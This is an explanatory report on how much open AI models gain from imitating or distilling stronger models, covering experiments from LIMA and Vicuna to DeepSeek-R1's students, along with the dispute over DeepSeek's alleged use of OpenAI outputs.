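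On 300 test prompts, human raters judged LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In a separate experiment with LLaMA-7B, Zhou and colleagues increased the number of training examples up to 16-fold, but ChatGPT's grades for the answers did not improve.

LIMA shows that open developers could give a model a chatbot's style without training it on a closed model's outputs. A thousand good human-written examples taught much of that style, although Zhou and colleagues found them laborious to write. In terms of the method gap, closed outputs contribute little if they supply only a style that developers could easily get elsewhere.

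The study by Zhou and colleagues is weaker evidence that fine-tuning can't teach capabilities, because it relied mainly on judgments of answer quality, which Gudibande and colleagues found can miss differences in capability. Later researchers have also questioned the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that the early studies only partly supported it, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that its supporters never precisely defined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities".

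### Evidence that imitation could teach more

Vicuna's developers soon found that fine-tuning on more imitation text could raise an exam score. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on different amounts of ShareGPT text and tested the resulting models on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

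| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2% | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.8 million | 37.3% | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B | 184 million | 44.1% | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B | 370 million | 47.1% | 6.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0% | 2.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | unknown | 70.0% | 7.94 |

Training on the smallest set, about 3,000 selected conversations, closed 62% of the gap to GPT-3.5 on MT-Bench but only 6% on MMLU, which fits the idea that models learn style first. But with 370 million tokens, the model closed 34% of the MMLU gap and matched an untuned base model almost twice its size, while its MT-Bench score hardly changed. Gudibande and colleagues saw no such benefit, but they stopped at 150 million tokens and used a different mixture of text, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

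Wang and colleagues also found modest improvements. Fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on ShareGPT text raised its MMLU score from 42.3% to 49.3%, its score on grade-school math problems from 14.5% to 27.0% and its coding score from 28.6% to 34.1%. ChatGPT scored 67.9%, 76.0% and 88.4%. Imitation closed about 27% of the gap on MMLU, 20% in math and 9% in coding. On a multilingual test, the fine-tuned model did much worse than the base model. Wang and colleagues concluded, partly in reply to Gudibande and colleagues, that imitation could bring significant improvements if the data covered a wide enough range of skills.

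Orca was the strongest early counterexample. In *Orca* (2023), Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4. They prompted both teacher models to explain their answers, often step by step, so that the training data would include some of the reasoning behind each one. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored 49.7%, compared with 23.3% for Vicuna-13B and 48.9% for ChatGPT. On AGIEval, which uses questions from college entrance and professional exams, it scored 41.7%, compared with 29.3% for Vicuna and 47.2% for ChatGPT.

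The fine-tuning text can explain the difference between Orca and Vicuna, but the base model can't, because both used the same one. Orca's text had both more examples and fuller explanations, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

Orca's tie with ChatGPT on BIG-Bench Hard depended on the test setup. Mukherjee and colleagues gave the models no worked examples. Wang and colleagues gave each model three in their version of the benchmark, and ChatGPT scored 66.1% while a LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on ShareGPT scored 40.4%. The two versions may differ in other ways, but the test without examples probably understated what both ChatGPT and the ShareGPT models could do.

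### What preference ratings missed

Preference ratings sometimes ranked models in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned partly on GPT outputs with a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on human-written examples. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003 and preferred the smaller model's 48.6% of the time and the larger model's 43.4%. Yet the larger model solved 60% of the grade-school math problems, compared with 25% for the smaller one. Human experts who judged each answer on its own also found more of the larger model's answers acceptable.

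The length and variety of the answers probably explain much of GPT-4's preference. Across Wang and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter models, the share of comparisons a model won correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in its answers. Wang and colleagues don't think GPT-4 was merely counting words, but a model that had learned to write long, varied answers clearly had an advantage.

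Agreement between judges did not guarantee that they were right. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons without ties, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. This makes GPT-4 a good substitute for human raters, but two judges can agree because they both favor the same confident style. In a small test on ten math questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20. With a reference solution, it did so only 3 times.

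The gap appeared even in side-by-side comparisons when the questions were harder. On MT-Bench's humanities questions, Vicuna-13B won 47.5% of its comparisons and GPT-3.5 won 53.8%. In math, the figures were 18.0% and 63.8%. So the early ratings were misleading partly because of what the raters could check and which questions they saw.

Imitation in 2023 affected ratings far more than benchmarks, so the open-closed gap would have nearly closed if measured by ratings but stayed wide if measured by exams and coding tests. A benchmark index such as the ECI is less likely to understate the gap in this way because it doesn't reward a confident tone. But the 6,000 synthetic quiz questions show that even a little imitation text can raise a benchmark score considerably when it closely resembles the test.

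### Which conditions of 2023 no longer hold

Gudibande and colleagues expected imitation to disappoint when the student's base model is much weaker than the teacher. By the same argument, imitation should work better as base models improve, and they have improved a great deal. Zheng and colleagues measured MMLU scores of 35.2% for the original LLaMA-7B and 70.0% for GPT-3.5. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B score 63% to 65%, and fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B score 73% to 74%. Small open models can now have as much exam knowledge as GPT-3.5, the closed model that developers tried to imitate in 2023, although today's closed models are also much stronger.

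Fine-tuning sets have also grown. Olmo 3's 20 billion tokens of SFT data are more than 130 times the largest amount that Gudibande and colleagues used. Their argument that fine-tuning text is too scarce to teach much applies less well at that scale.

The answers used to train imitation models in 2023 were also short. In the data sets Wang and colleagues examined, answers averaged 65 tokens in Alpaca's data and 358 in ShareGPT's. A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, and in later experiments, training on such traces raised math and coding scores far more than the imitation of 2023 did.

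Developers now also use closed models as graders, a possibility Gudibande and colleagues raised but did not test. The recipe for Tülu 3, a family of open models from 2024, uses GPT-4o to score several answers to each of 271,000 prompts, then trains the student to favor the higher-scoring ones. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) estimates that the scoring cost about $10,000. It also reports that an 8-billion-parameter student can do without both GPT-4o's scores and the larger models' answers, so a closed grader may sometimes be easy to replace.

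## What a student learns from reasoning traces

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, along with six smaller models that it had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, including its reasoning traces. On hard math problems, all six did far better than GPT-4o, a leading closed model of the previous year. Less than two years earlier, Gudibande and colleagues had found that broad imitation left benchmark scores flat.

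### DeepSeek's distilled students

In the experiment described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek generated 800,000 examples with R1 and used them to fine-tune open models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The students received no reinforcement learning after this supervised fine-tuning. The effect of distillation was unusually easy to measure because both the teacher and the students were open. Outsiders could read the traces, test the teacher, and compare each student with the model it started from. When a developer distills a closed model in private, outsiders usually see only the finished student.

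The table gives the share of problems each model solved on a single attempt. AIME is an American high-school math competition, MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
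| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Teacher, DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 78.3% | 65.0% | 38.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within about 7 points of R1 on AIME and 9 points on GPQA, although R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 21 times as many.

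The smallest student learned much more math than science. It solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, but it scored only 33.8% on GPQA, whose questions have four options. That is 9 points better than guessing, while R1 is more than 46 points better. This fits the view from 2023 that models get most of their knowledge from pretraining. A trace can show a small model how to work through a problem, but the model may lack the knowledge of chemistry or physics that the problem requires. The largest student, at 70B, did best of the students on GPQA despite scoring slightly lower than the 32B student on AIME.

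*Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared fine-tuning on reasoning traces with fine-tuning on ordinary answers, taking into account the computing power each used. The traces were reliably worth using only for students with about 7 billion parameters or more. Traces that led to wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as those that led to right ones, so a small student that often fails also wastes a lot of computing power. DeepSeek's 1.5B student is still a real improvement in math, but its scores don't show whether the improvement justifies the computing power needed to run it.

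### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested how well a 32B model could perform without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning on math, coding and science problems for more than 10,000 steps, then compared the result with the student trained on R1's text.

| Training of the 32B model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
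| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| SFT on R1's text | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The weaker result roughly matched that of QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size, which scored 50.0% on AIME, so it wasn't just a botched run.

R1 had itself learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, on a much larger base model. DeepSeek therefore compared reinforcement learning on a small model with reinforcement learning on a large model followed by distillation into a small one, which doesn't show that copying beats reinforcement learning in general. Model size seems to matter a lot. When DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on its own 7B and 16B models early in the project, their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully, and they tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Small models can sometimes improve without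 a teacher, though. In another run, a 7B Qwen model specialized in math reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version.

The 25.6-point difference on AIME is therefore the benefit of having a strong teacher, regardless of who built it, and DeepSeek built its own. The difference would count toward the distillation contribution only if open developers had needed traces from a closed model and could not have trained a comparable teacher themselves.

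### How much text, and from which teacher

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which part of the recipe for R1's students mattered. Most used 31,600 examples and the same student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then scaled up the best recipe to 1.2 million examples (850,000 in math, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science). Their project had already released three smaller data sets, and the scores rose with each release.

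| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 15.0% | 8.0% | 24.6% |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% | 31.8% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% | 44.1% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% | 47.0% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% | 53.7% |

OpenThinker3 scored almost 15 points higher than OpenThinker2 on AIME 2025 with only about a fifth more examples, so the amount of text can't explain all of the improvement. Much of it came from better questions. In the coding experiments, the best source of questions gave an average score 17 points higher than the worst, even though R1 wrote every answer.

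Discarding traces with wrong answers, by contrast, brought no significant improvement. A student can apparently still learn something useful about how to approach a problem from a trace that ends in a wrong answer.

Guha and colleagues also compared three teachers, each of which answered the same kinds of questions. The table shows the student's average score on eight math, coding and science benchmarks for each teacher.

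| Teacher | Student trained on code questions | Student trained on math questions |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3% | 41.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0% | 30.6% |

Alibaba's open-weight QwQ-32B was the best teacher, although R1 is the stronger model. R1 beats QwQ by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 points on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. QwQ may be the better teacher because it and the student both belong to the Qwen family, which could make its text easier for the student to learn from. Guha and colleagues didn't test this with a student from another family.

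For distillation, a weaker model may work as well as the best closed model or better, and an open one may be good enough. OpenThinker3's traces came from an open teacher, and the closed models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini only helped select the questions.

Some researchers have instead used very little data. Two data sets from 2025, s1 and LIMO, each contain about 1,000 difficult questions chosen by hand. Guha and colleagues credit s1 with improving its model through careful selection alone, but when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on their own data, it did better in math, coding and science than when they used LIMO or a later version of s1. A small set may work better with a larger student that already has most of the skill.

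Comparisons between distilled models also depend on who runs the tests. Guha and colleagues report that OpenThinker3 beats DeepSeek's 7B student by 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond, using their own measurement of 33.2% for DeepSeek's student. DeepSeek measured it at 49.1%, which would cut the lead to less than 5 points.

### Closed teachers and summaries of traces

Closed developers usually hide their models' traces, so the R1 and OpenThoughts results don't directly show how much a student can learn from a closed model. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview as teachers and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. The training text included what the paper calls summaries of the closed models' reasoning. Allouah and colleagues evaluated the student on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH,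 the collection of competition problems from which MATH-500 is drawn.

| Training text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini's traces | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude's traces | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT's traces | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The large improvement on GSM8K probably overstates how much arithmetic the student learned. Wang and colleagues report that the much older LLaMA-13B solved 14.5% of grade-school problems without any imitation training, so Llama-3.2-3B's score below 1% suggests that it mostly failed to give answers in the required form. Training on bare answers fixes the form but teaches the model to answer without working through the problem. Training on traces teaches it to write out the steps, and a 3B model that does so can probably manage each step of a grade-school problem.

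On MATH, the traces added only 1 to 5 points over bare answers. Hidden reasoning is probably not the main cause of the small gain, because the same student did about equally well with an open teacher, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, whose full traces were available. With that teacher, the student reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH. The student's size is a more likely limit, though Allouah and colleagues also cut the open teacher's traces off at about 1,000 tokens, which is short for a hard problem. R1's traces averaged 8,793 tokens on the competition problems that DeepSeek used to study it.

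Allouah and colleagues found that the student learned less from summaries than from full traces, but generally more than from final answers alone. Developers may also be able to recover some of what a summary leaves out. Allouah and colleagues cite 2026 work by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, who trained a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from a closed model's summaries and answers, then fine-tuned students on the reconstructions. But the evidence from closed teachers here comes from one very small student and two math benchmarks. It shows that hiding traces doesn't stop distillation, but gives little indication of how much a large open model would gain from summaries on frontier problems.

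A closed developer can also alter its model's text to make it less useful for training. Antidistillation sampling, one such defense, steers the teacher away from text that would help a student improve. Allouah and colleagues tested it with the open teacher. On GSM8K, it cut the student's score from 57% to 34%, at a cost of 5 points to the teacher's own accuracy. But they had trained this student on all of the traces equally. A more careful developer can give each trace y for a problem x a weight proportional to

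e^(η v(x, y))

Here v(x, y) estimates how much training on that trace would improve the student's answers to a separate set of problems, and η sets how strongly the developer favors the best traces. With this weighting, the student recovered to 52%. Allouah and colleagues treat that as a minimum because a real developer could also send new prompts or rewrite the traces.

### New ability or better use of old ability

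A student's score can rise in two ways. It may learn to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may more often produce a solution that it would previously have found only now and then. Researchers try to separate the two by letting a model attempt each problem many times. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

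1 − (1 − p)^k

A model's pass@k is its chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over all the problems. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will probably fail on a single attempt, but has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

In a made-up example, a base model solves an easy problem 50% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. After more training, it solves the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one never. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 26% to 45%, but its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts, falls from almost 100% to 50%.

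Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards beat their base models on one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a math benchmark, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the base model produced at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved.

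Yue and colleagues got a different result for distillation when they compared DeepSeek's 7B student with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it started from. The student stayed clearly ahead no matter how many attempts both models got. They conclude that distillation can add reasoning patterns that the base model lacks. However, they tested only one distilled student, which was trained on an unusually large amount of text.

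Part of the explanation is that RLVR trains a model on the difference between its right and wrong attempts, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all eight of its attempts about 85% of the time. With a teacher's solution, it has something to learn from every time.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, looked more closely at what the teacher's text adds. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model only on a teacher's solutions to questions that the model had already solved in at least one of its own attempts. Its single-attempt accuracy rose, but it could not solve a wider range of problems, and it got worse at the hardest ones. A student that DeepSeek had trained on R1's text improved in both single-attempt accuracy and the range of problems it could solve. Kim and colleagues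 conclude that a teacher's reasoning style only makes a student more reliable, and that the student needs new knowledge from the teacher to solve new problems.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples differed from Kim and colleagues' training set in size, in how much new knowledge they contained, and probably in difficulty. The experiment does show that distillation doesn't automatically extend what a model can do, and that the choice of questions matters.

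In a medical experiment, most of the gain from distillation came from choosing better among answers the base model could already produce. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each of 1,273 multiple-choice questions from a model before and after distillation. The average share of correct answers rose from 71.4% to 76.2%. The model's most common answer changed from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. In most of the 159 cases, the right answer had been the base model's second most common answer. On questions the base model had got right, the rate of faulty reasoning steps rose by 6 percentage points. The test probably understates new ability, because a model can easily reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question at least once in 64 attempts.

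Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a model abilities that its base model lacks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that it can if developers choose and order the training problems well. The paper also cites studies in which longer and more carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve. The answer matters for the method gap. If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, open developers who lose access to closed teachers would have to rely on better base models, and distillation's contribution could be large. If it can also produce new abilities, those developers could use it to replace more of what closed teachers supply.

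### Tests outside the training domain

Guha and colleagues set four benchmarks aside until they had chosen their recipe. OpenThinker3 did well on three of them, scoring 53.3% on AIME 2025 (up from 8.0% for the untuned model), 42.7% on another math competition (up from 2.0%) and 51.7% on newer programming problems (up from 16.3%). So the student had not merely memorized the benchmarks used to choose the recipe, though these three still tested math and coding, the same kinds of problems it had trained on.

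On the fourth benchmark, the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, OpenThinker3 scored 10.2%, below the untuned model's 12.7%. None of the other reasoning models in the comparison, including DeepSeek's 7B student, beat the untuned model either.

Agent work was even further from the students' training. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tested DeepSeek's 7B student on agent benchmarks, where it never scored above 2.5%. Several 32B models built for software work averaged between 11% and 35%, but they are much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Still, the 7B student had solved more than half of the AIME problems, so its low agent scores are strong evidence that its traces had not taught it a general ability to carry out tasks.

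A score on one benchmark can therefore be very misleading about what a student has learned. DeepSeek's 7B student scores far above GPT-4o on AIME but about the same on GPQA. An index such as the ECI should be less sensitive to this problem than any single test, if it includes enough tests outside the areas where developers distill most.

### Capability without the method

Another experiment by Kim and colleagues comes close to separating a capability from the method that produced it. They trained a 1.5B model with reinforcement learning, which raised its score on a set of math problems from 62.6% to 74.8%. They then applied supervised fine-tuning to the original model, using the trained model's correct answers, and it reached 74.2%, about 95% of the gain without any reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the original model on its own correct answers raised its score by only 0.8 points, so the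 trained model's answers must have contained something that the original model's did not.

Someone who had only those answers could have built the 74.2% model without knowing how the 74.8% model was trained. The answers contain the results of that training, but not the training problems the model failed, the rule for scoring its attempts, or the settings that kept the training stable.

A developer can know a lot that never reaches the student, as R1 shows. DeepSeek used automated checks to reward correct answers, and added a reward for sticking to one language, which made the traces easier to read but slightly lowered performance. It also tried scoring each reasoning step separately and searching through possible solutions as a chess program does, but abandoned both. Nobody could reconstruct these decisions from the 800,000 examples. The public knows about them because DeepSeek described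 them in a paper, and closed developers publish much less about their methods.

Traces give a developer a target for its own training because they show what successful reasoning looks like, including when a model checks its work and when it abandons an approach. A distilled student can also be a good starting point for reinforcement learning. DeepCoder-14B, one of the coding models that Yue and colleagues tested, began as DeepSeek's 14B student, and its developers then trained it further with RLVR. They still needed their own problems for that training, and their own tests to check the answers.

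The difference matters most when developers move on to new kinds of tasks. Training environments are simulated workplaces where a model practices and a program scores the result. A developer that knows how to build them can make new ones for accounting or laboratory work. A developer that has only distilled has to wait until another company's model can do those tasks, then collect that model's outputs.

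## What is known about DeepSeek's use of OpenAI's outputs

DeepSeek's R1 was the teacher in several of the experiments above, and many other developers have trained models on its reasoning traces. If R1 learned to reason from OpenAI's models, some of what its students gained came indirectly from a closed model. Soon after R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using its models' outputs. DeepSeek says R1 did not learn from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models.

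DeepSeek could have collected OpenAI's outputs without training R1 on them, or trained R1 on them without gaining much. OpenAI can see in its records who used its API and what they asked, but only DeepSeek's training data would show whether R1 was trained on those outputs. Measuring the gain would require training a second version of R1 without them and comparing the two.

### OpenAI's accusations

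R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and did about as well in math. By DeepSeek's measurements, R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems and o1 79.2%. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI and its main backer, Microsoft, said shortly after the launch that DeepSeek had trained R1 on data stolen from their models. They made the accusation without publishing data that outsiders could check.

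OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) that DeepSeek employees had extracted reasoning outputs from OpenAI's models, and that some of R1's reasoning structures and phrases resembled those of OpenAI's models. It also said the employees had used OpenAI models to grade answers and to filter and rewrite training data.

In its April 2025 report, the committee called it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. In one of its two press releases, it said DeepSeek's model "was likely trained" on material unlawfully obtained from American models. It left out "likely" in the other, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). The committee relied on what American AI companies told it, so its report does not independently confirm OpenAI's account.

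OpenAI is well placed to know whether DeepSeek employees queried its models, but it can't see what they did with the answers. Employees of a rival company might query a model to compare it with their own, to get help with code or to try a training method they later abandon. The resemblance between the models' reasoning is more direct evidence about training, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI doesn't publish o1's reasoning traces, although R1's are available in full.

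OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter to the committee on 12 February 2026. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI wrote of DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American AI companies. OpenAI made the letter public, according to *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property to Train its Own Models* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. OpenAI's new claims were about the past year and the models DeepSeek was preparing, so they add little to what is known about the original R1.

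Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and now leads a research center at Georgetown University, reviewed the public evidence two months later. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models. But she said public information did not make clear how much this had helped them, and she thought it unlikely to be the main reason they could follow American companies so quickly. She called Anthropic's report, which gives numbers of accounts and exchanges, the most detailed that American companies had published. Even exact counts would not show how much distillation improved a developer's models, because they measure only how much text the developer collected.

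### DeepSeek's reply to Nature's reviewers

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer to the accusation in September 2025, when Nature published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed version of the original R1 paper. The researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

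R1 started from V3-Base, which DeepSeek had only pretrained. In the paper's supplement, DeepSeek writes of V3-Base's training data, "we exclusively use plain web pages and e-books, without incorporating any synthetic data." DeepSeek then concedes that "some web pages contain a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", which may have passed on knowledge from other models indirectly.

DeepSeek also writes that it "did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" during the cooldown, the last part of pretraining, when the developer makes smaller and smaller changes to the model and usually trains it on better text. Text added during the cooldown can affect the finished model more than the same amount of text added earlier, which may be why DeepSeek addressed this stage separately.

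In these statements, DeepSeek accepts that its pretraining data may contain OpenAI's text but denies putting it there on purpose. The distinction between accident and intent is not sharp, because developers filter web pages for quality, and a filter that favors clear, well-organized answers could favor chatbot text even if nobody designed it to. DeepSeek noticed the OpenAI-written answers, but its statement doesn't make clear whether it tried to remove them.

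DeepSeek also describes the source of the example text for R1's later training. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand reasoning traces, which it calls cold-start data. To make them, it had R1-Zero, its earlier reasoning model, attempt each problem several times, and it kept readable attempts with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more using these as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says it used its own V3 to polish the reasoning and the summaries.

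This account is more specific than the one in the original January 2025 paper. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes the earlier text, which listed several ways of collecting cold-start data. One was "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers". The text didn't specify which models, so on its own it allowed for a closed one. The later account leaves much less room for that, although DeepSeek gave it only after the accusation had become public.

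After the first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, which it also used to train the models distilled from R1. It says a partly trained version of R1 wrote about 600,000 of them, on math, code, science and logic. When a simple rule couldn't check one of R1's answers, V3 compared it with a reference answer. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek employees used OpenAI's models as graders, but both accounts could be true if that grading was for another experiment or a later model.

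The remaining 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks. Some came from the data that DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3. Neither of DeepSeek's denials covers that data, because one is about reasoning examples and the other is about V3-Base's pretraining. According to DeepSeek's earlier technical report on V3, the company's previous model, V2.5, generated the general answers and human annotators checked them. This leaves open what V2.5 was trained on.

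Outsiders can't verify most of this because DeepSeek has published only samples of its training data. Stanford CRFM credited DeepSeek for naming the models that generated its synthetic data, but gave it no credit for its account of how it acquired data overall, partly because DeepSeek hasn't fully described the steps from V3 to R1. The company's general policy page also mentions licensed data from outside suppliers, which might contain chatbot answers. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*, a post by someone who had published a critique, also criticizes the training data disclosure as opaque and says the work is hard to reproduce.

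Two AI researchers interviewed by Nature found the denial credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the paper's reviewers, said he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples, but that other groups' attempts to replicate R1 suggested it hadn't needed them. Tunstall's argument is more useful because it doesn't depend on trusting DeepSeek's description of its data.

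### The American agencies' advisory

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a much broader accusation in a joint advisory about DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say DeepSeek has run an organized campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models, including R1. This directly contradicts DeepSeek's account if the data included reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

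The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Some of these models came out too late to have been used for the first versions of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and January 2025. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also on the list, came out at the end of September, well after the period the agencies give.

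Of the listed models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available in time to help train the original R1. Two others, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't exact OpenAI model names. If the first refers to GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, it was also available in time. If they refer to GPT-4.1 mini and nano, released in April 2025, both came too late.

The agencies may be using "R1" and "V3" for whole series of models. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, so it could have used Claude 3.7 to help train the May version of R1. It could have used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only for later models, such as V3.2. If so, the list is plausible apart from the end date, but most of it is about models that came after those at the center of the original dispute.

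The list also contains none of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, which OpenAI says R1 replicated. GPT-4 and GPT-4o do not produce long reasoning traces of the kind R1 writes, and GPT-4o is much worse at competition math. DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4 or GPT-4o for other purposes, such as writing ordinary answers or grading.

The skills that the agencies list suggest the same conclusion. They include legal tasks, several kinds of writing, question answering, assistant behavior and work as an agent. The list doesn't include competition math or programming, where R1's results attracted the most attention, although one item is writing with the help of reasoning drafts, and the agencies say elsewhere that DeepSeek targeted reasoning.

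The NSA, CISA and FBI may have evidence that outsiders don't, such as intelligence or records from several companies. But their account of DeepSeek doesn't include the number of queries, examples of copied text or an estimate of how much any model improved. They conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the six companies' AI development. A large campaign shows that a developer expected to benefit, but the actual benefit also depends on what the developer already had and how it used the text. Five months earlier, using only public evidence, Toner thought distillation probably wasn't the main factor.

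The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But that data need not have cost much. R1's 800,000 examples average about 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. At $60 per million tokens, OpenAI's launch price for o1's output, that much text would have cost about $260,000, less than 5% of the published figure. Using a teacher model could have saved DeepSeek far more than that in research, but training costs don't normally include research.

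### Signs of a teacher in a model's text

Outsiders who can't see a developer's data sometimes look for a teacher's influence in the finished model. Soon after DeepSeek released V3, users noticed that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. A model doesn't keep a record of where its training text came from, and when asked its name, it gives an answer that its training has made likely. The web contains many conversations in which a chatbot says it is ChatGPT, so a model can learn that answer without its developer querying OpenAI's models.

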